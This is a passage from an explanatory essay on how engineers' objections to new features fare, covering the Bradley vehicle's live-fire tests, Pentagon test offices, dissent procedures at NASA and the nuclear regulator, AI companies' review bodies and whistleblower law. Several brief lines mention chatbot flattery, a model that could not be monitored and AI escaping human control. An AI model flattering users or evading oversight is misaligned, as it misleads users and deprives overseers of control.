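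The restaurant result could mean that weaker employees complain more. The experiment with 45 people makes this explanation less likely, because the participants judged written material and had never worked with the employee. But all the participants were playing a role, and a manager who depends on an engineer's skill might react differently.

Burris's categories also suggest a reason to object early. Once managers have approved an addition, criticising it means challenging an accepted plan rather than defending the existing design. Critics of OpenAI's erotic mode were challenging an accepted plan from the start, because Sam Altman had announced the mode without warning employees.

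### Moral and business language

Employees often choose business arguments because they expect managers to prefer them. A study by Scott Sonenshein, described in the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007), found that people who raised social issues at work emphasized the economic side and played down the moral one, especially with people of higher status.

This may be a mistake. Mayer, Ashford and colleagues concluded in *The money or the morals?* (2019) that moral language was the most influential kind, especially when it fitted the organisation's values or mission. Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause* gives the example of a campaign for clean drinking water, which managers at a water utility are more likely to support than managers at a paper mill. The study's evidence came from surveys of 141 working adults, 88 pairs of employees and managers, and another 305 pairs,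 according to a press release, *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed linking morality* (2019).

But in the one experiment, the economic argument worked better than the moral one. The researchers asked 170 adults to imagine supervising a factory where an employee had suggested a green technology. Mayer suggested that participants may have answered as they thought managers should. That is possible, but the surveys have weaknesses too. They relied on memories of real requests, and employees may have used moral language mainly when they already expected a sympathetic manager.

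The research was also about persuading managers to support a cause, which is different from persuading them to give up a product. Apple's case nevertheless fits the idea that moral arguments work better when they match a company's values. Apple had advertised its commitment to privacy for years, so its critics could ask it to keep its word. A company that sells targeted advertising would have been less vulnerable to the same argument.

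### What software engineers can do about their concerns

A good argument may fail if the person making it has no power. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) found in *It's about power* that even relatively powerful software engineers often could not resolve their ethical concerns, partly because of insecure personal circumstances and their organisations' incentives. The study drew on a survey of 115 people and 21 interviews across five continents, and respondents' concerns included military uses.

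More recent surveys cover software workers in general, not just staff at the leading AI companies. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 75 of 123 practitioners who had noticed ethical issues in their software felt that their opinions were valued, but 30 of 121 said they could rarely or never intervene. IT Brew (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 developers, in which over half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Their regret does not show that they objected at the time or that an objection would have been justified.

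*The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene for ethical reasons but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making. Someone who adjusts the weight of a reward signal, for example, may think of it as routine tuning.

A preference for numbers can also exclude some objections. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, argues that widely used methods such as model cards (standardised summaries of a model) favour what people can quantify and marginalise complaints based on experience. The testers who thought ChatGPT felt "off" faced this problem. Numbers still have the advantage that someone who distrusts the objector can check them.

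### What keeps an objection alive

Most of these disputes lasted longer than one meeting, some for decades. An objection is more likely to survive if somebody writes it down, but the record is of limited use until somebody with authority reads it. The committee responsible for ALGOL 68's publication refused to forward the minority report, but people could still read it in the *ALGOL Bulletin*. At Boeing, the December 2015 email about a single faulty sensor later helped investigators establish what employees had suspected, but it had not changed the design.

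The most useful records contain a prediction, a deadline and a way to check the outcome. Stroustrup's undated warning about C++ did not include all three. A critic of a new feature could instead predict that, within two years, a particular set of programs will take 20 per cent longer to compile.

An alternative design gives managers an option besides yes or no. Because Croteau offered a compromise version of the F-16, the Air Force had to explain why it needed more than that. Wirth's ALGOL W let programmers try a smaller language than ALGOL 68. Communication Safety may have made it easier for Apple to withdraw its scanner, since Apple could still claim to be protecting children.

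Allies with budgets can keep an idea going when its supporters lack authority. The Fighter Mafia, for example, depended on Pentagon money for its design studies and later on Schlesinger's support. Friendship with a manager is a poor substitute for such backing. The University of Notre Dame describes a study in which employees who had strong relationships with their leaders were no more likely to raise challenging concerns, and the leaders were no more receptive. A powerful ally may also want something different, as the Fighter Mafia found when Schlesinger let the Air Force add missions.

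A test that others can repeat is valuable because it does not depend on the objector's reputation or on the objector staying in the job. Any analyst with an aircraft's weight, thrust and drag could calculate Boyd's specific excess power. Outside researchers could attack NeuralHash without Apple's agreement, and Abelson and colleagues praised Apple for publishing its design and delaying the launch after the attacks appeared. Tests of unreleased AI models are harder to repeat because outsiders need the company's permission to use the models.

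## Formal channels, test offices and legal protection

An engineer with a good argument still needs someone who is obliged to listen to it. Governments and companies have set up test offices, change boards, dissent procedures and laws against retaliation partly for this reason. They differ greatly in strength, and four questions bring out most of the differences:

| Institution | Who can trigger a review? | Must anyone answer in writing? | Can it stop the change? | Who controls its budget? |
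|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's operational test office | The law, for major weapons | Yes, to the defence secretary and Congress | No, but full production must wait for its report | The defence secretary and Congress |
| Configuration steering boards in the US armed services | The service, at least once a year | Not to individual critics | Yes | The service buying the weapon |
| NASA's formal dissent procedure | Anyone on the project | Yes | Only if a senior official agrees | NASA, which funds its technical authorities separately from projects |
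| Differing professional opinions at the US nuclear regulator | Any employee | Yes | Only if a senior official agrees | The regulator |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The company's rules on dangerous capabilities | Not to individual critics | No, it advises | OpenAI |

### How the Bradley got a turret and missiles

The Bradley Fighting Vehicle shows why independent testing matters and how hard it is to get. It is an armoured vehicle that carries infantry into battle and supports them with its own weapons. The US Army started the project in 1964. The historian W. Blair Haworth wrote in a 1998 Usenet post that nobody in 1964 had a clear idea what such a vehicle was supposed to do.

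By about 1975 the infantry and the armoured cavalry, which scouts ahead of the main force, both needed to replace their ageing vehicles. The Army merged their requirements. In 1976 a task force recommended a common vehicle with a two-man turret and a missile launcher, and the turret cut the infantry squad from nine to seven, according to History of War's *M2 / M3 Bradley Infantry Fighting Vehicle (USA)*. Infantry officers worried that too few soldiers would be left to fight on foot.

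The missile was the TOW, a guided anti-tank weapon. The Army at first argued that one vehicle could not both hunt tanks and support infantry. But the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD) wanted the missile, and the Army found no better way to get more TOWs into its existing units.

The vehicle also had to swim and fit into transport aircraft. Haworth thought both requirements were questionable, and they limited the size of a vehicle that now had to hold much more. Swimming also caused problems. *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight*, by POGO, an advocacy group that campaigns against government waste, reports that 11 Bradleys sank or swamped in training between 1980 and 1987.

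### Burton's demand for live-fire tests

James Burton, an Air Force colonel at the Pentagon and an ally of Fighter Mafia leader John Boyd, wanted the Army to fire real anti-tank weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition. The Army relied mainly on computer models. GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987) found that the data behind those models came from 1959 trials in Canada, the last comprehensive series of such tests on armoured targets.

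In 1983 OSD proposed a joint programme to test aircraft, ships and vehicles this way. The Marine Corps recommended against it, and the Army, the Navy and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted more study. Only the Air Force supported it, with conditions. The objectors said that the tests would duplicate existing work and cost a lot for an uncertain return. The Joint Chiefs added that simulation had generally been successful. All the services eventually agreed to take part, provided that OSD did not set up a joint test force.

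Burton and the Army were partly arguing about different things. GAO breaks down the chance that an enemy destroys a vehicle like this:

P(kill) = P(engaged) × P(hit, if engaged) × P(kill, if hit)

If the three chances on the right are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, the chance of a kill is 0.14. Live-fire tests measure only the last of them. The Army expected the Bradley's speed, weapons and tactics to reduce the others. In principle, halving the chance that an enemy engages the vehicle reduces the risk as much as halving the chance that a hit destroys it. But GAO reported in *Bradley Vehicle* (November 1986) that the Army had not shown that the Bradley could cover and conceal itself well enough. GAO therefore considered the vehicle's ability to carry troops safely "questionable".

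### Where to aim

The Army began the tests in March 1985. *Bradley Vehicle*, a GAO report from February 1986, concluded that the first phase did not realistically show the vehicle's vulnerability or likely casualties, and that the test conditions made the vehicle look less vulnerable than it was. The Pentagon official who monitored the tests, the job Burton held, reported that the Army had avoided catastrophic losses by aiming away from critical areas. He also wanted to measure casualties per shot instead of damage to the vehicle.

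For the second phase, OSD told the Army to choose its shots using combat data. The Army drew an ellipse around the vehicle's apparent centre and let the test director pick points inside it. The Army claimed that 68 per cent of hits would fall inside the ellipse because gunners aim at the centre. OSD's programme manager replied that the correct figure was 39 per cent.

He was right. About 68 per cent of normally distributed errors fall within one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread), but only if they vary in one direction. A shot can miss both sideways and vertically. In two directions, the share of hits within k standard deviations is:

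share = 1 − e^(−k²/2)

For k = 1, this is 0.39. Real gunners were even less accurate, and only 29 per cent of the rocket-propelled grenade hits recorded in combat fell inside the Army's ellipse. The error mattered because the Bradley's less vulnerable components were closer to the centre. GAO found no evidence that the Army intended to bias the tests but thought its method probably biased them.

Burton's side wanted shots drawn at random from the pattern of hits in past wars. The Army's analysts reasonably objected that random selection can waste an expensive vehicle on a shot whose result is obvious, or repeat a shot that has already given testers the information they need. A scientific board then proposed a compromise. Testers would choose the direction and the distance from the centre at random, out to three standard deviations (about 99 per cent of shots by the formula above), but would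 skip near-duplicates and score clearly catastrophic shots without firing them.

Neither method could produce a precise casualty rate from so few shots. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987) noted that the Army did not plan to fire a statistically significant number of rounds from some of the likely weapons. If five of ten shots destroyed a vehicle, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent. The tests were much better at revealing surprises, which GAO considered one of their main advantages over models.

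### What the tests changed

The tests ended in May 1987 and showed that the Bradley was "highly vulnerable" to anti-armour weapons, according to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992). The Army responded with a new version, the A2:

- Steel plates on parts of the hull and turret raised protection from 14.5 mm to 30 mm ammunition.
- Liners inside the crew compartment caught fragments that a hit would throw off the armour.
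- Designers moved missiles and cannon ammunition to less vulnerable places.
- The fuel system emptied the exposed upper tanks first.
- A 600-horsepower engine replaced the 500-horsepower one, because the changes made the vehicle heavier.

The Army left out a second shot for the fire extinguishers because of its cost. The improvements also came late. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported GAO's estimate that the Army would have bought 5,000 of its planned 6,882 Bradleys by the end of 1988, when it expected to finish testing.

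Twenty Bradleys were lost in the 1991 Gulf War, 17 of them to friendly fire. Crews praised the vehicle and felt safer in the A2, but this is weak evidence that the new armour saved lives. Most of the destroyed Bradleys that Army researchers examined had been hit by tank guns or other weapons far more powerful than the armour was meant to stop. Some crews also undid part of the redesign by carrying extra ammunition wherever it would fit, because they were more afraid of running out.

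Congress had meanwhile made such tests compulsory. The defence authorisation act for 1987 barred the new vehicles and aircraft it covered from going beyond low-rate production until they had undergone realistic survivability testing, with fuel and ammunition on board. The tests had to come early enough for engineers to correct any faults. The defence secretary could waive them only by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

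The joint programme had no budget for targets, and its officials spent much of their time asking the services for vehicles. The act also required each new weapon's programme to pay for its own tests, so a sponsor could no longer prevent a test simply by failing to supply targets.

Burton had left by then. In January 1986 he testified to a House subcommittee alongside senior Army officers who defended the vehicle. According to his memoir, *The Pentagon Wars*, the Air Force had already tried to move him to Alaska, and dropped the idea after protests. In 1986 it ordered him to a base in Ohio, and he retired instead. He had been largely right about the need for the tests, and much of what he wanted became law, but he lost his Air Force career.

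The Bradley grew because two branches of the Army had to share it and because OSD insisted on the missile over the Army's initial objections. GAO found in 1986 that the vehicle's original mission, to carry infantry and support them in combat, had not changed. HBO's 1998 film of Burton's memoir, which made the Bradley a popular example of feature creep, presents the turret and missiles largely as the whims of foolish generals. Haworth counted more than sixty substantive errors in the film, though he credited Burton with "a very genuine display of moral courage".

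### The Pentagon's test office

In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee operational and live-fire tests independently of the armed services. Operational tests show whether ordinary troops can use a weapon in realistic conditions, and live-fire tests show what happens when it is hit. A major weapon cannot enter full production until the director has reported on its tests to the defence secretary and Congress. The director cannot veto production, however, so the secretary may go ahead despite a bad report.

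The office has still caught serious faults. POGO gives three examples:

- The Air Force approved full production of the C-17 transport aircraft without testing mass parachute drops. The office demanded a test, which showed that turbulence behind aircraft flying in formation could collapse soldiers' parachutes.
- An upgraded M1A2 tank moved its turret and main gun without a command and fired a machine gun unintentionally. The Army changed the design.
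- The makers of the Javelin missile changed its design more than 50 times after its 1993 tests. The office insisted on testing it again, which led to a change that eliminated launch failures.

POGO chose these cases to defend the test office, so they do not show how often it succeeds. But the Javelin is a good example of reassessing a system after it has changed, which Boeing failed to do with MCAS. Fifty small changes can add up to a different weapon, and approval of the old one is little evidence that the new one should be approved.

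The test office's weakness is that others can ignore it or withhold information from it. In December 2000 a Pentagon advisory board found that many programmes moved to the next stage even though test results clearly showed they were not ready. In January 2002 the Pentagon exempted missile defence from its usual requirements process. Thomas Christie, who had supported the campaign for a light F-16, now ran the test office. He had a legal right to missile defence test data but had to negotiate for it.

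Christie later argued that most of the necessary rules already existed but officials did not follow them. In POGO's *Refusing to Misunderstand the Defense Acquisition Problem*, he describes the MV-22, the Marine Corps version of the tilt-rotor V-22. Its makers planned to test a dangerous loss of lift in 103 flight conditions. Managers cut the plan to 49, and pilots flew only 33. In April 2000 an MV-22 crashed during an operational test, killing 19 Marines. The programme later completed the missing tests, and the aircraft entered service.

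In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He wrote in a memo that a review had found redundant functions and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Half as many people cannot examine as many programmes in the same depth, though the services still test their own weapons and some duplication was probably wasteful. Congress had made the office independent of the services but not of the secretary, who is responsible for the programmes it evaluates.

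### Boards that control changes

A change board can refuse an addition before engineers build it, as General Slay's committee could on the F-16, whereas test offices usually find problems afterwards. A 2008 law required each US armed service to set up configuration steering boards for its major weapons programmes. The boards, made up of senior officials, had to meet at least once a year for each programme and review any change to requirements, or any significant technical change, that could delay the programme or raise its cost. Programme managers also had to suggest requirements that the service could reduce or drop.

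GAO reported in 2011 that the services had held the annual board meeting for 74 of 96 programmes the year before. Most meetings neither reviewed changes to requirements nor discussed reducing them. The boards could refuse additions, but some programme managers, who knew best what their programmes could do without, were reluctant to suggest cuts because they feared that their superiors would take away the money saved.

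People may drop a weak proposal if they know a board will examine it, so a meeting with no changes to review is not necessarily a failure. An auditor who counts decisions would miss that benefit.

To deliver weapons faster, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon in August 2025 to close its joint requirements process, in which a council of senior officers reviewed what each service wanted to buy. This removed a chance to refuse excessive requirements, but the loss may be small. Christie had seen little evidence that the process significantly changed what programmes' advocates first proposed.

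### Dissent at NASA and the nuclear regulator

After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators found that engineers had tried three times to get images of possible damage to its wing while it was in orbit, and managers had not obtained them. NASA then strengthened its rules for disagreement. A member of a project team who disagrees with a decision can now accept it anyway or lodge a formal dissent:

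1. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations.
2. They take this document to the next level of management.
3. The official there decides and gives reasons.
4. The dissenter can appeal, if necessary up to the head of NASA.

The first step is useful because it separates disagreements about facts from disagreements about how much risk to accept. NASA also has technical authorities, who are senior engineers and safety and medical specialists. Their funding does not come from the project they check, so the project manager cannot punish them by cutting their budget.

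A launch in 2006 showed the limits of this system. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against flying the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them, and they did not appeal further because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery landed safely, but that does not prove the two officials wrong, since a flight with a serious risk will usually still succeed. Their objections did not stop the launch, but Griffin knew what they thought and had to take responsibility for rejecting their advice.

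The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US nuclear power plants, allows its employees to file a differing professional opinion. The employee can help choose one member of the three-person panel that reviews it. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides, and the employee can appeal. An employee working on a document can also refuse to sign it, and can attach the reasons.

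In 2013 Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on newly discovered faults. The NRC rejected his opinion and then his appeal, and the plant kept running. The NRC published the documents in 2014, so outsiders could at least compare his reasoning with the agency's.

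Two years later, seven NRC engineers who believed that nearly all US reactors had a flaw in their electrical systems petitioned the agency as private citizens to order repairs or shutdowns. Any member of the public can file such a petition, so the engineers did not need the agency's internal dissent procedure to make it respond.

### Reviewers at AI companies

The main AI companies have review bodies too, but these answer to executives who also want to release products. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders decide. Since 2024 a board committee has had the authority to delay a release, though its members depend largely on the company's staff for information.

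The advisory group also has a narrow remit. The 2025 version of OpenAI's rules concentrated on biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself. Flattery and erotic conversations were outside those categories, so the testers who doubted the April 2025 update could not rely on the group to take up their concerns. The wellbeing council opposed the erotic mode but had no power to stop it.

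Google's release of its chatbot Bard in March 2023 shows how little an advisory review may achieve. The New York Times reported that two employees whose job was to review AI products recommended against the launch because they believed Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the Times, Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for such reviews, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks.

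Gennai said that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and listed additional risks. She also said that reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to go ahead, because Bard was an experiment. If that was the rule, reviewers could describe a danger but could not formally recommend against release. Google released Bard with a warning that it could make mistakes, and pointed to limits on its early use. Those precautions may have reduced the risk, but when a manager can rewrite reviewers' objections, senior executives cannot tell what the reviewers thought. NASA's joint document avoids this problem by recording both positions.

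Employees can also report concerns outside a product review. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, with a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. In its safety policy from the same month, Anthropic promised staff a way to report possible breaches of that policy anonymously. These channels are best suited to reporting broken rules, while a researcher who thinks the rules are too weak needs somebody with the authority to change them.

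Unclear rules are another problem. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that the company was developing its policies on contact with outsiders "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. They addressed the letter to the board committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI replied in public, but no rule required it to answer each point or to let an independent panel review the dispute.

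Outside assessors could provide some of the missing independence. Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026 to give them ongoing, "employee-like access". In its reply to the researchers' letter, OpenAI said it would announce details of the contracts within weeks, according to Financial Express. Until an assessor starts work, employees have no new place to take their concerns.

An assessor's contract with an AI company will matter as much as its access to the company's models. The officials who ran the Pentagon's live-fire programme were allowed to run tests but had to beg for vehicles. An assessor who depends on an AI company for models, computing power and fees could be in a similar position, especially if the company can end the contract after a critical report. The assessor would be more independent if the fees were fixed in advance and the company could block publication only of details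 that would help attackers or reveal trade secrets.

### What the law protects

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks the employees worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed.

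US government employees already have broader protection. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects civilian employees who disclose gross waste or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if nobody has broken a law. A 1988 law protects members of the armed forces who take complaints to Congress, but it came too late for Burton. Neither law gives general protection to someone who merely disagrees with a lawful policy.

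California extended a version of this idea to AI companies in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations may not retaliate against certain employees for reporting a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

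An employee can therefore report a danger even when the company has done nothing illegal. But the protection has strict limits:

- It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.
- A risk is catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and only if it involves certain kinds of behaviour, such as helping to make weapons or escaping human control.
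- The employee must go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act.

The second limit excludes most of the harms that people feared from ChatGPT's flattery and its erotic mode. If a chatbot contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate conversations, no single incident would reach the threshold. The third limit excludes warnings to journalists and outside researchers. SB 53 might protect a safety researcher at OpenAI who warned the attorney general about a model that could not be monitored, but it would not protect the researcher for giving the same warning to METR.

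The European Union's whistleblower directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. An employee may go to the authorities without telling the company first. The directive also protects going to the press in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public.

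From August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of the AI Act, and the European Commission opened a channel for reporting them in November 2025. The directive applies to conduct that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of the law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee who thinks a risk assessment was careless can argue that the company broke that duty. An employee who thinks the assessment was thorough but disagrees with the company's decision probably has no protection.

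In the United States, senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI. It would also stop companies from using contracts to take those rights away. The bill had not passed by the end of 2025. Without it, protection depends on the state and on which law the employee thinks the company has broken.

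For somebody working in California, the position in 2026 was roughly this:

| What the employee discloses | To whom | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the company broke a law | A government agency | Yes, under general whistleblower law |
| A specific catastrophic danger from a frontier model | The attorney general, or a manager | Yes, if assessing or managing such risks is part of the employee's job |
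| The same danger | A journalist or an outside research group | Not under SB 53 |
| A lawful military contract | A journalist | Usually none |
| A lawful feature that makes users dependent | Anyone outside the company | Usually none |

Secrecy law makes the last three cases riskier. A 2016 federal statute protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law. A researcher who reveals a lawful but worrying model design could lose their job and be sued. The Google employees who opposed Maven had a similar problem, because buying and selling software for drones was legal and the contract restricted publicity.

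There are good reasons not to protect every disclosure. Companies would struggle to plan if any employee who disliked a lawful decision could publish it, and the details of a dangerous capability may help people misuse it. But a company can let employees discuss lawful decisions with named outside experts who are bound to confidentiality. This would protect most secrets and still give critics someone independent to talk to.
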